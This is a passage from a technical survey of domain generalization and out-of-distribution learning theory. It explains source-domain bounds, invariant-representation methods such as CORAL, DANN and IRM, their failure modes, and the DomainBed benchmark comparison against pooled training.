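where $I$ is larger when the domains look more alike in the model's feature space, and $K$ describes the curvature of that space. The theory requires $K$ to be positive and assumes covariate shift. More examples per domain do not reduce this term. For fixed $I$ and $K$, going from one source domain to three reduces it by 42%, and going from three to six reduces it by another 29%.

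They tested the effect of $N$ on three image collections: PACS, OfficeHome, and Digits-DG, which contains digits from four different datasets. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 with ordinary pooled training on one, two or three source domains. In a fourth condition, they added three artificial domains to the three real ones, for a total of six. They made the artificial domains from pairs of the real ones using MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of images from different domains.

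In most cases the gap shrank as the number of source domains grew. The exceptions were photos as the target in PACS, where the results fluctuated without a clear trend, and clip art as the target in OfficeHome, where the number of sources made less difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that photos may be relatively similar to the source domains, and that the sources may cover clip art poorly. Pretraining could also plausibly explain the photo result, since a network that has already learned from photos has less to gain from additional domains.

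The experiment is fairly weak evidence that more domains lead to better predictions, partly because it measured target error minus training error. That gap can shrink even if target error stays the same, because training error may well rise when one model has to fit several styles. The OfficeHome comparison by Xu and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it measured target accuracy itself, but in both experiments more domains meant more images. A cleaner test would hold the total number of images constant and vary only the number of domains. Another problem is that the artificial domains in the six-domain condition only recombine material from the three real ones.

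### Guarantees without any assumption about the target

The assumption that source and target domains are drawn from the same meta-distribution is often unrealistic. A health service might want to use a diagnostic tool developed at large research hospitals in rural clinics, but the hospitals are not a random sample from a population that includes such clinics. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) assume no relation between the sources and the target. No method can then guarantee a low error, so they seek a classifier that does as well as the source evidence can justify.

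Their definition has three parts:

1. Some classifier in the class has an error below $\alpha$ on every one of the $N$ source domains. It need not do well on the target.
2. The *benchmark set* $\mathcal{B}$ contains every classifier in the class whose error is at most $\beta$ on every source domain, where $\beta$ is somewhat larger than $\alpha$.
3. On any target $T$ whatever, the learned classifier $\hat f$ must do at least as well as the *worst* member of the benchmark set, apart from a small allowance $\varepsilon$:

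$$R_T(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{B}}R_T(f)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } T.$$

The classifier is compared with the worst member of the set because, without an assumption about the target, the source data give no reason to prefer one member to another. The guarantee is useful if every member works well at the rural clinic, but if some fail there, the learned classifier may fail too and still meet the requirement. Any member of the set meets it, since none can do worse than the worst member, so it is enough to find one.

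The coloured digits show how weak this guarantee can be when the class contains only two rules, one based on colour and one on shape. The colour rule errs less than the shape rule in both source domains, so any $\beta$ that keeps the shape rule in the benchmark set also keeps the colour rule. Since the colour rule errs 90% of the time in the target domain, the guarantee permits an error of 90%. Preferring the shape rule because its error rate is constant across domains would require an extra assumption about the target, which this approach is designed to avoid.

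#### The cost in labelled examples

Dwork and colleagues calculate how many labelled source examples a learner needs in the worst case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;N\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where $d$ is again the VC dimension. The first factor reflects the difficulty of telling a classifier with error $\alpha$ from one with error just above $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.10$, it is 20 for $\beta=0.20$ but 60 for $\beta=0.15$.

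The product $N\times d$ is more surprising, because a classifier that only has to do well on the $N$ source domains needs a number of examples that grows with $N+d$. With 50 hospitals and a VC dimension of 100, the sum is 150 and the product is 5,000, ignoring other factors.

The product arises because different bad classifiers may fail at different hospitals. In the proof, one classifier has low error at every hospital, and each hospital has its own group of classifiers that exceed the error limit only there. Data from one hospital cannot rule out the classifiers that fail only at another, so the learner needs a large sample from each. On the target, the classifier that is good at every hospital makes no errors and every other classifier in the class is wrong half the time, so the learner has to identify exactly the right one.

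The cost falls sharply if members of the benchmark set may exceed the error limit at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources, provided that this share amounts to at least one source. The factor $N$ becomes $1/\gamma$:

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

With 500 hospitals and $\gamma=5\%$, the factor falls from 500 to 20. The learner has to rule out only classifiers that fail at more than 25 hospitals, and it can detect such widespread failures by sampling hospitals at random. One of their procedures repeatedly picks a hospital, draws a small batch of its data and records which classifiers do badly on it. It then selects the classifier with the fewest bad batches.

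The drawback is that the larger benchmark set may include classifiers that fail at up to 25 hospitals. If the rural clinic resembles those 25, the guarantee may be of little use there. This relaxation makes sense for a developer who suspects that a few source hospitals have faulty data, but less so for one who thinks the unusual hospitals are the best guide to the target.

The same approach reduces the number of labelled examples needed when there *is* a meta-distribution. The procedure in the 2025 paper needs enough data to estimate every classifier's error at each hospital, so its total grows with $N\times d$. With a fixed $\gamma$, the new procedure's total grows only with $d$. The number of source domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the bound on the share of new domains where the classifier fails increases by at least $\gamma$.

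#### A small labelled sample from the target

A developer might hope to reduce the need for source data by labelling a few cases at the rural clinic. Dwork and colleagues prove that this doesn't help in the worst case. The required number of source examples stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of labelled target examples reaches the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

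A sample of that size is enough to learn from the target without source data. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about a thousand labelled cases, ignoring $\delta$ and constants. The threshold is lower, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, when no member of the benchmark set makes any errors on the target.

No amount of unlabelled target data helps with the basic construction either. The target inputs have the same distribution whichever classifier is right, so they cannot be used to choose between classifiers.

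These results concern the worst case, so a few labelled target examples may still be useful in practice. At a clinic, for example, 50 labelled X-rays might reveal that one of two leading classifiers fails. The theorem shows that a small target sample is not guaranteed to reduce the amount of source data required.

### Generalizing from one training distribution

All the guarantees above use several source domains as evidence about new ones. With a single training distribution, OOD theory must instead rely on assumptions about the labelling rule and about what can change. Aaronson and colleagues assume *sparsity*, which means that the correct label depends on only a few features of the input. In the cats-and-dogs example, the misleading rule uses every feature that the correct rule uses, plus the top-left pixel.

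Suppose each input has $p$ features and the true rule depends on at most $s$ of them. The learner considers only classifiers that use at most $s$ features, and chooses any that fits the training data perfectly. Let $A$ be the set of features used by the true rule, the learned classifier or both. The theorem requires the features in $A$ to have the same joint distribution in the training data and the target. All other features may change in any way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on every such target is then at most $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of training examples is at least

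$$C\,\frac{d+s\log p}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers restricted to a fixed choice of $s$ features. The term $s\log p$ accounts for not knowing which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features $p$, increasing by half when $p$ rises from 100 to 1,000.

The proof uses the fact that whether the learned classifier agrees with the true rule depends only on the features in $A$. If those features have the same distribution in training and in the target domain, the classifier and the true rule disagree equally often in both. Ordinary learning theory bounds how often they disagree on the training distribution, so it bounds the target error too.

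A more general version allows the distribution of the features in $A$ to change, as long as any event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in the target has at least $r$ times that probability in training. The number of examples needed then rises by a factor of roughly $1/r$. Another extension covers rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, which matters because the individual inputs to a neural network are often not meaningful.

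The condition on $A$ includes the features that the *learned* classifier uses, which limits what the theorem can guarantee in advance. If the limit $s$ is loose enough to allow the misleading pixel rule, the learner may choose that rule, since it fits the training data perfectly. The pixel is then in $A$, and because its colour changes in the target, the theorem no longer applies. A developer therefore needs to set a tight limit on the number of features, or know that the features in use will keep a similar distribution.

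Sparsity also cannot decide between two rules that are equally sparse. Treat the colour and shape of the coloured digits as one feature each. A learner restricted to one feature then chooses colour, just as pooled training does. Aaronson and colleagues have a version of their theorem for noisy labels, which bounds the target error by

$$\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon.$$

Here opt is the lowest training error in the class, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and target error for any one classifier. For the coloured digits, classifying by colour gives opt = 0.15, and classifying by shape gives $\lambda = 0.25+0.25=0.50$. Colour and shape give different labels in 32.5% of the training data but 70% of the target data, so $r$ is about 0.46. The bound is therefore 140%, which guarantees nothing. Several source domains would provide evidence against relying on colour, but sparsity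 does not.

Sparsity may still help when irrelevant features are the main problem. Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear model on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it in Texas. Only 287 of the 711 columns in the data came from the features usually chosen for this task. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts both income groups equally.

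| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, accuracy in California barely changed, while accuracy in Texas eventually fell by more than 9 points. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association, not a test of their theorem, because they compared one column at a time and the theorem concerns the joint distribution. Part of the drop may come from their data preparation, which turned categories found only in California into columns of zeros in Texas.

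A developer without Texan data could have avoided most of the loss by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out Californians. That model used 449 columns, and its accuracy in Texas was 0.6 points below the best. Choosing the sparsest of the models with nearly equal accuracy in California would have narrowed the gap further.

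## Learning representations that do not depend on the domain

Whereas sparsity limits how many features a model may use, many domain generalization methods restrict which ones. They train a *representation* $\Phi(x)$, the list of features that a network computes from an input before its final layer classifies it, and require those features not to depend on the domain. Tamang and colleagues describe such "domain-agnostic representations" as the shared aim of domain generalization and OOD generalization. The phrase has at least three meanings, and under two of them a representation can be domain-agnostic even if it contains only a spurious feature.

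### Three meanings of "domain-agnostic"

In the weakest sense, a predictor does not depend on the domain if it receives only the input $x$ and no domain label. Any model $f(x)$ trained on pooled data meets this condition. Its predictions can still depend on the domain because the input often reveals it. For example, a network can tell a sketch from a photo without a label. Similarly, Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that a model that does not receive a person's race or gender can still be biased, because other inputs may correlate with these attributes.

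A stronger requirement is that the features have the same distribution in every domain, $P_i(\Phi(X))=P_j(\Phi(X))$. Someone who saw only the features could not tell which domain an example came from.

In the remaining sense, a representation does not depend on the domain if the same classifier on its features is best in every domain. Training losses usually score predicted probabilities, so for two classes this means that the label is equally likely given the same feature values in every domain, $\mathbb{E}_i[Y\mid\Phi(X)]=\mathbb{E}_j[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) distinguishes this condition from matching feature distributions across domains, either overall or within each class, $P_i(\Phi(X)\mid Y)=P_j(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$.

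These requirements lead to different conclusions about the coloured digits. The two labels are about equally common, and colour mismatches the label equally often for both, so about half the images are red in every domain. The table compares the two source domains.

| Requirement | Colour alone | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor receives only the input | Met | Met |
| Same feature distribution | Met | Met |
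| Same feature distribution within each class | Not met | Met |
| Same best classifier | Not met | Met |

A method that only matches feature distributions can therefore keep colour, and it will use colour rather than shape because colour gives the lower training error. Matching the target's feature distribution as well would not help, since half the target images are red too.

Matching distributions can also reject a feature whose relationship to the label is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variances of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ are both 10 in one source domain and both 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in both domains, even though the distribution of $X_1$ differs between them. The best prediction from both features gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.09 in the first domain and 0.05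 in the second, so no single rule that also uses $X_2$ is best in both.

### Matching feature distributions

The 2013 paper that named the field also proposed an early method of this kind. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, start from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. They summarize domain $i$ by its mean embedding $\mu_i$, which records the average similarity between the domain's examples and any given input. If $\bar\mu$ is the average of these embeddings, the differences between the $N$ source domains are

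$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2 .$$

For suitable kernels, $V$ is zero exactly when all the domains have the same input distribution. Their method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, has three steps:

1. Compute the similarities between all $n$ training inputs (a matrix $K$) and between all their labels (a matrix $L$).
2. Find a small number of new features, described by a matrix $B$, that maximize

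$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(B^\top L(L+n\varepsilon I)^{-1}K^2B\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\big(B^\top KQKB+B^\top KB\big)} .$$

3. Compute these features for each new input from its similarities to the training inputs, and classify on that basis.

The numerator is large when the new features vary with the label. Without it, the method could make $V$ small by discarding all the information in the inputs. The first term of the denominator is the value of $V$ for the new features, and $Q$ contains the weights that turn similarities into $V$. The second term penalizes complexity. The small constant $\varepsilon$ smooths the similarities between labels. The maximization reduces to a standard eigenvalue problem.

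Muandet and colleagues assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable or varies smoothly with $P(X)$. Like Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, they still give the predictor the target domain's input distribution. Early researchers could therefore seek features that do not vary between domains and still give the predictor information about its domain.

Later methods add a penalty to the training of a neural network. *Deep CORAL* (2016) matches the covariances of features, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly pairs of features vary together. The original method compares one labelled source with one unlabelled target, using a formula that *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) sets out. Domain generalization researchers apply covariance matching to the source domains themselves, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* describes.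 With $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_i$, a version that compares every pair of sources minimizes

$$\frac{\hat R_1+\dots+\hat R_N}{N}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared norm, written with double bars, is the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the coloured digits, suppose a network has two features, shape and colour, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Their covariance is 0.40 in one source domain and 0.30 in the other, so the unweighted penalty is $2\times0.1^2/16=0.00125$. Dropping either feature reduces the penalty to zero, but dropping shape gives a lower training error than dropping colour.

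Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed formula with a second classifier $c$, which learns to predict the domain from the features:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\hat R(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,\hat L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\Phi).$$

Here $w$ is the ordinary label classifier and $\hat L_{\text{domain}}$ is the error of the domain classifier $c$. Training makes $c$ better at recognizing domains while changing $\Phi$ to make this harder. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as a zero-sum game between two networks. A *gradient reversal layer*, which *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) identifies as the key addition, makes it possible to train $w$, $c$ and $\Phi$ together. The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient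 on the way back, so $\Phi$ is updated to hinder the domain classifier instead of helping it.

With three equally common source domains, the domain classifier would ideally be right only a third of the time. But that would not prove that the distributions match, because a more powerful classifier might still find a difference.

### Invariant risk minimization

IRM looks for features that have the same best classifier in every source domain. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a constrained problem:

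$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_i R_i(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_i(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } i.$$

Each constraint contains a minimization of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_i\Big[R_i(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_i(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

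The gradient shows whether making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in domain $i$. If so, a better predictor exists for that domain.

On the coloured digits, the penalty is positive for a predictor that uses colour and zero for one that uses shape. Pooled training on colour alone gives each prediction a confidence of 85%, or log-odds of 1.73. That is too low for the domain where colour is right 90% of the time and too high for the one where it is right 80% of the time. With the logistic loss, the gradients in the two domains are $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$ and $1.73\times(0.85-0.80)=+0.087$. They cancel in the pooled average, so pooled training stops there, but the penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.015. A predictor that uses shape with 75% confidence has a gradient of zero in both domains.

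The strength of the penalty also matters. In the same calculation, the loss summed over the two domains is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so adding the penalty gives shape the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

With this penalty, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the target, but Arjovsky and colleagues found that the trained model was not perfectly invariant, particularly for its most extreme outputs. They suspect that there were too few examples with such outputs to estimate small differences between domains. They also acknowledge that matching features within each class could in principle have solved this task equally well.

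### Methods that need no domain labels

All the methods above compare labelled domains. Others seek stable features in undivided data, and each replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

*Data augmentation*, such as recolouring the digits, relies on changes that the developer already knows to be harmless. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast it with IRM, which is meant to discover unknown invariances. Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, but blurring a mammogram could make a spiky mass look smooth, and the model from Duke had to tell spiky masses from smooth ones.

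*Disentanglement* aims to put separate causes of variation into separate features. On PACS, some features would record the animal and others the drawing style, and the classifier would use only the animal features. Domain labels, if available, help identify the features to drop. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* describes a method by Piratla and colleagues that learns common and domain-specific components, then discards the domain-specific ones after training. Without domain labels, a method can rely on the assumption that the underlying causes vary independently. Independence is not enough to identify the causes, because if two causes follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, every rotation of them also gives two independent features. The assumption is also false for the coloured digits, where shape and colour agree in 67.5% of the pooled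 images.

*Sample reweighting*, or stable learning, weights training examples to remove correlations between features. On Waterbirds, it would give more weight to the rare waterbirds on land, so that background no longer helped to predict the bird, without anyone having to identify background as the problem. The approach assumes that a spurious feature is informative only because it is correlated with a stable one. That is plausible for backgrounds but wrong for the coloured digits, where colour adds information that shape lacks. Even after reweighting, colour would be right in 65% of the cases where colour and shape conflict.

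*Distributionally robust optimization* without domain labels trains for the worst group of examples that could be hiding in the data. One version considers every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the examples. The assumption is that the target will resemble some such group. With the 0–1 loss, the worst group contains as many of the model's mistakes as possible, so its error rate is

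$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{e}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $e$ is the average error. For $\alpha=0.5$, that is 30% for the colour rule and 50% for the shape rule. A classifier with a lower average error never does worse by this measure, so it gives no reason to switch to shape. Losses that score probabilities can give a different ranking, because they distinguish between mild and severe mistakes.

Domain labels do not change this approach's outcome. In the worse of the two source domains, predicting from colour is wrong 20% of the time and predicting from shape is wrong 25% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a solution for the worst source domain also satisfies the optimality conditions for some weighted average of the source errors. Under any weighting of the two sources, predicting from colour is right at least 80% of the time.

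Another option is to infer the domains, as in environment inference. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* reports that Matsuura and Harada cluster a dataset that isn't divided into domains, then train adversarially, treating the clusters as domains. This works only if the clusters reflect something like style. If they follow the classes instead, the training will remove the information the classifier needs.

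### The cost of identical feature distributions

Matching distributions limits accuracy when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of domain A and 90% of domain B, and the features have the same distribution in both. A classifier that uses only these features must predict class 1 for the same share $q$ of examples in each domain.

In domain A, let $a$ be the share of examples that the classifier wrongly assigns to class 1, and $b$ the share that it wrongly assigns to class 0. The predicted share of class 1 exceeds the true share by exactly $a-b$. The error rate is $e_A=a+b$, so

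$$|q-0.5|=|a-b|\le a+b=e_A .$$

The same argument gives $|q-0.9|\le e_B$. Adding the two,

$$e_A+e_B\;\ge\;|q-0.5|+|0.9-q|\;\ge\;0.4 .$$

At least one domain must therefore have an error rate of 20% or more, even if the original inputs fully determine the label. Zhao and Gordon prove the general result, with the difference in class proportions in place of 0.4. They study fairness, with two groups of people instead of two domains.

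Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions and state that accuracy in domain B would be at most 20%, but it could reach 60%. A classifier with no errors in domain A predicts class 1 half the time. In domain B, all those predictions could be correct, and the classifier would also be right about the 10% of examples in class 0.

The bound is an argument against forcing domains to match, so its relevance depends on which domains a method matches. In domain adaptation, these include the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions of source and target differ. In domain generalization, training matches only the sources. If class proportions differ among the sources, matching them raises source error, which a developer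 can see. If only the target's proportions are unusual, the bound doesn't apply, because the target's features need not match those of the sources.

Matching can also fail when both domains have the same proportion of each label. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single number as input. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value makes the two distributions identical, but the labels now conflict, because the label is 1 in the upper half of the source and in the lower half of the target. Any classifier that uses the new values is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

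Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept improving. The decline fits the theory but is weak evidence that class proportions were responsible, since the collections also differ in other ways.

### How many source domains invariant risk minimization needs

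IRM does not require matching distributions, so the argument about class proportions does not apply to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues identify a different weakness, using a model in which each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. All the features are normally distributed given the label, and the learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ source domains.

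Suppose the input is a linear mixture of the features and the representation is also linear. Then, apart from degenerate cases, IRM recovers the ideal predictor when $E>d_e$. When $E\le d_e$, its best solution relies on environmental features.

For example, suppose two environmental features have equal variance. Their averages for the positive class are 2 and 1 in the first source domain, and 1 and 2 in the second, with the opposite signs for the negative class. Each feature's average changes between domains, but their sum averages 3 for the positive class in both, so it looks stable and satisfies the IRM constraint. In a target domain where the positive-class averages are −2 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third source domain with averages of 2 and 2 would rule out the sum, because no combination of the two features would then have the same relation to the label in all three.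 In general, each new domain adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and there are $d_e$ unknowns.

Under this model, the three source domains of PACS would be enough for at most two environmental features, and images plausibly have far more. The coloured digits have one environmental feature, colour, and two source domains, so IRM's success on them is consistent with the theorem, although the network in that experiment was not linear. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that two domains might often be enough in practice, but their theorem for the linear case requires more domains than the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

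Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few domains, a predictor using *only* environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have lower error than the ideal predictor in source domains where those features are informative enough.

For non-linear representations, they construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the source data and all the features elsewhere. It agrees with the ideal predictor on nearly all the training examples, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. On a target far enough from every source, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled source data for nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, its error can exceed 97%. Similar results hold for several successors of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in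 risk between domains.

This proves that a bad solution exists and that the practical objective barely penalizes it, but not that training a real network leads to it. Even so, it removes the guarantee that was IRM's main advantage over methods that simply do well on the source domains.

### Measuring invariance in trained networks

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested how invariance relates to accuracy in practice. They split a network's error on an unseen domain into four parts:

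- **Underfitting** is the error on the source domains.
- **Inseparability** is the additional error that would remain even if someone trained the final layer on the unseen domain's own labels.
- **Misalignment** is the further error that arises when one final layer has to serve both the source and the unseen domains.
- **Classifier non-invariance** is the rest, which arises because training fitted the final layer to the sources alone.

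They measured invariance by training another classifier to recognize the domain from the features. One of their datasets was a variant of the coloured digits, in which each digit has its own colour within a domain and the colours change between domains. Every method, including pooled training, produced features that matched across the source domains. This invariance was not sufficient, since the unseen domains remained easy to distinguish and the error on them was usually above 80%.

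One result from that dataset supports learning invariant features. With the right penalty strength, a method that penalizes statistical dependence between features and domains achieved invariance on the unseen domains too, and its error there fell to 9%. The problem with the other methods was that their invariance did not extend beyond the source domains.

The results differed on the second dataset, Camelyon17, which contains 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled by whether it shows a tumour. Its designers kept class proportions equal across hospitals. Invariance across source and unseen hospitals did not correlate with error, and inseparability was the largest part of the error for the better models. As training went on, the features became less specific to each hospital but also less useful for classifying images from unseen hospitals.

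Galstyan and colleagues then took a network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, froze its features and trained only the final layer. The hospitals were still easy to tell apart from the frozen features.

| Method | Features | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Trained from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Pooled training | Frozen | 13.8% | 7.7% |
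| Pooled training without weight decay | Frozen | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO | Frozen | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | Frozen | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Galstyan and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant representations are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful domain generalization. The frozen network did well with features that varied between hospitals, which supports the claim that invariance is not necessary. This does not show that invariance caused the network trained from scratch to do worse, because the frozen network had also learned from a large set of photographs and had a different design, either of which could explain much of the improvement. Galstyan and colleagues leave the causal question open.

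### Matching within classes, and keeping what is specific to a domain

Supporters of invariance can answer the argument about class proportions by matching features within each class. Any classifier that uses such features has the same error rate on a given class in every domain, so its target error cannot exceed its error on the worst class, whatever the class proportions, as with the groups in subpopulation shift. Galstyan and colleagues prove the special case in which a model that makes no errors on the sources also makes none on the target.

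*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proposes class-by-class matching for domain adaptation. This is difficult in that setting because the target examples usually have no labels. In domain generalization, all source examples have labels, so a method can compare the classes directly. The guarantee still requires the match to hold in the target, which nobody can check in advance.

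Class-by-class matching also fails if the mix of examples within a class differs between domains. In the coloured digits, 0 to 4 form one class. If one domain contained mostly zeros and another mostly fours, the distribution of shapes within that class would differ, even though each shape would still be classified the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues prove for a simple model with discrete inputs that matching within classes then almost always rules out the correct features. The same problem can arise in medicine when one hospital sees more advanced cases of a disease than another.

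Recent work has moved the matching from features to predictions. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, argue that most domain generalization research neglects differences in class proportions. If pneumonia is common at hospital A and an enlarged heart at hospital B, they warn, a method that matches overall feature distributions may match one disease to the other. Their bound on target error includes a term for differences in $P(Y\mid X)$ and another for examples close to the boundary between classes. They therefore avoid matching $P(X)$ and minimize

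$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{const}} .$$

The first term is a classification loss that gives more weight to the hardest examples in each class. The second pushes apart the predictions for examples of different classes, especially when they are close together. The third averages the predictions for each class in each domain, then pulls the averages for the same class together. Each average counts equally, so 900 pneumonia images from one hospital do not outweigh 20 from another.

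This avoids the forced error of 0.4, because the model can predict pneumonia more often at the hospital where it is more common. But it still has part of the weakness of class-by-class matching. If one hospital's pneumonia cases are at an earlier stage and harder to recognize, a well-calibrated model should be less certain about them on average, but the third term pushes the hospitals' averages together.

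Other researchers would keep domain-specific information rather than remove it. Galstyan and colleagues suggest starting from a rich representation and concentrating on the classifier that uses it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues went further and gave the predictor information about the domain, so it is not "domain-agnostic" in even the weakest sense. The choice between their approach and that of Cao and colleagues depends on why the domains differ. If two hospitals see different proportions of the same diseases, consistent predictions for each disease are a reasonable aim. But if their doctors would give the same X-ray different diagnoses, a model that predicts the same label for both hospitals cannot match both diagnoses.

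## Whether methods that use domain labels beat pooled training

CORAL, DANN and IRM all require labels showing which source domain each training example came from. If this information is the main advantage of having several source domains, methods that use it should beat pooled training. On most standard datasets, they either do worse than pooled training or beat it by less than a percentage point. The clearest exception is the coloured digits, but even there the advantage depends on how researchers choose the final model.

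### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization methods, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) introduced DomainBed, a shared set of tests for comparing methods under equal conditions. DomainBed contains seven image collections: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, the coloured digits, a set of rotated digits, Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from four camera locations) and DomainNet (a larger collection in styles such as clip art and sketch).

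Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight methods that use domain labels. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN match feature distributions across domains, and C-DANN does this within each class. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, MLDG trains the network to generalize from some source domains to others, and Mixup blends images from different domains. For each method and target domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. They then repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

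Someone then has to pick one of the 20 models, which is difficult without target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of doing so:

- **Source validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples held back from the source domains. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- **Leaving out a source domain** means training without each source in turn and picking the settings that work best on the omitted domains. This assumes that sources and target come from the same meta-distribution.
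- **Target validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid test, since it uses target data, but include it for reference.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Method | Source validation | Left-out source domain | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
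| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, no alternative beat pooled training by more than 0.9 points on average. Pooled training also beat the best published result on all four datasets where they compared the two, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They attribute this improvement over published results mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They note that some older methods might also improve with the same techniques, so their results do not refute the earlier papers.

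On the coloured digits, every method scored between 51.5% and 52.0% with source validation, but with target validation IRM reached 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than pooled training, so its slight average lead in the last column comes entirely from the coloured digits.

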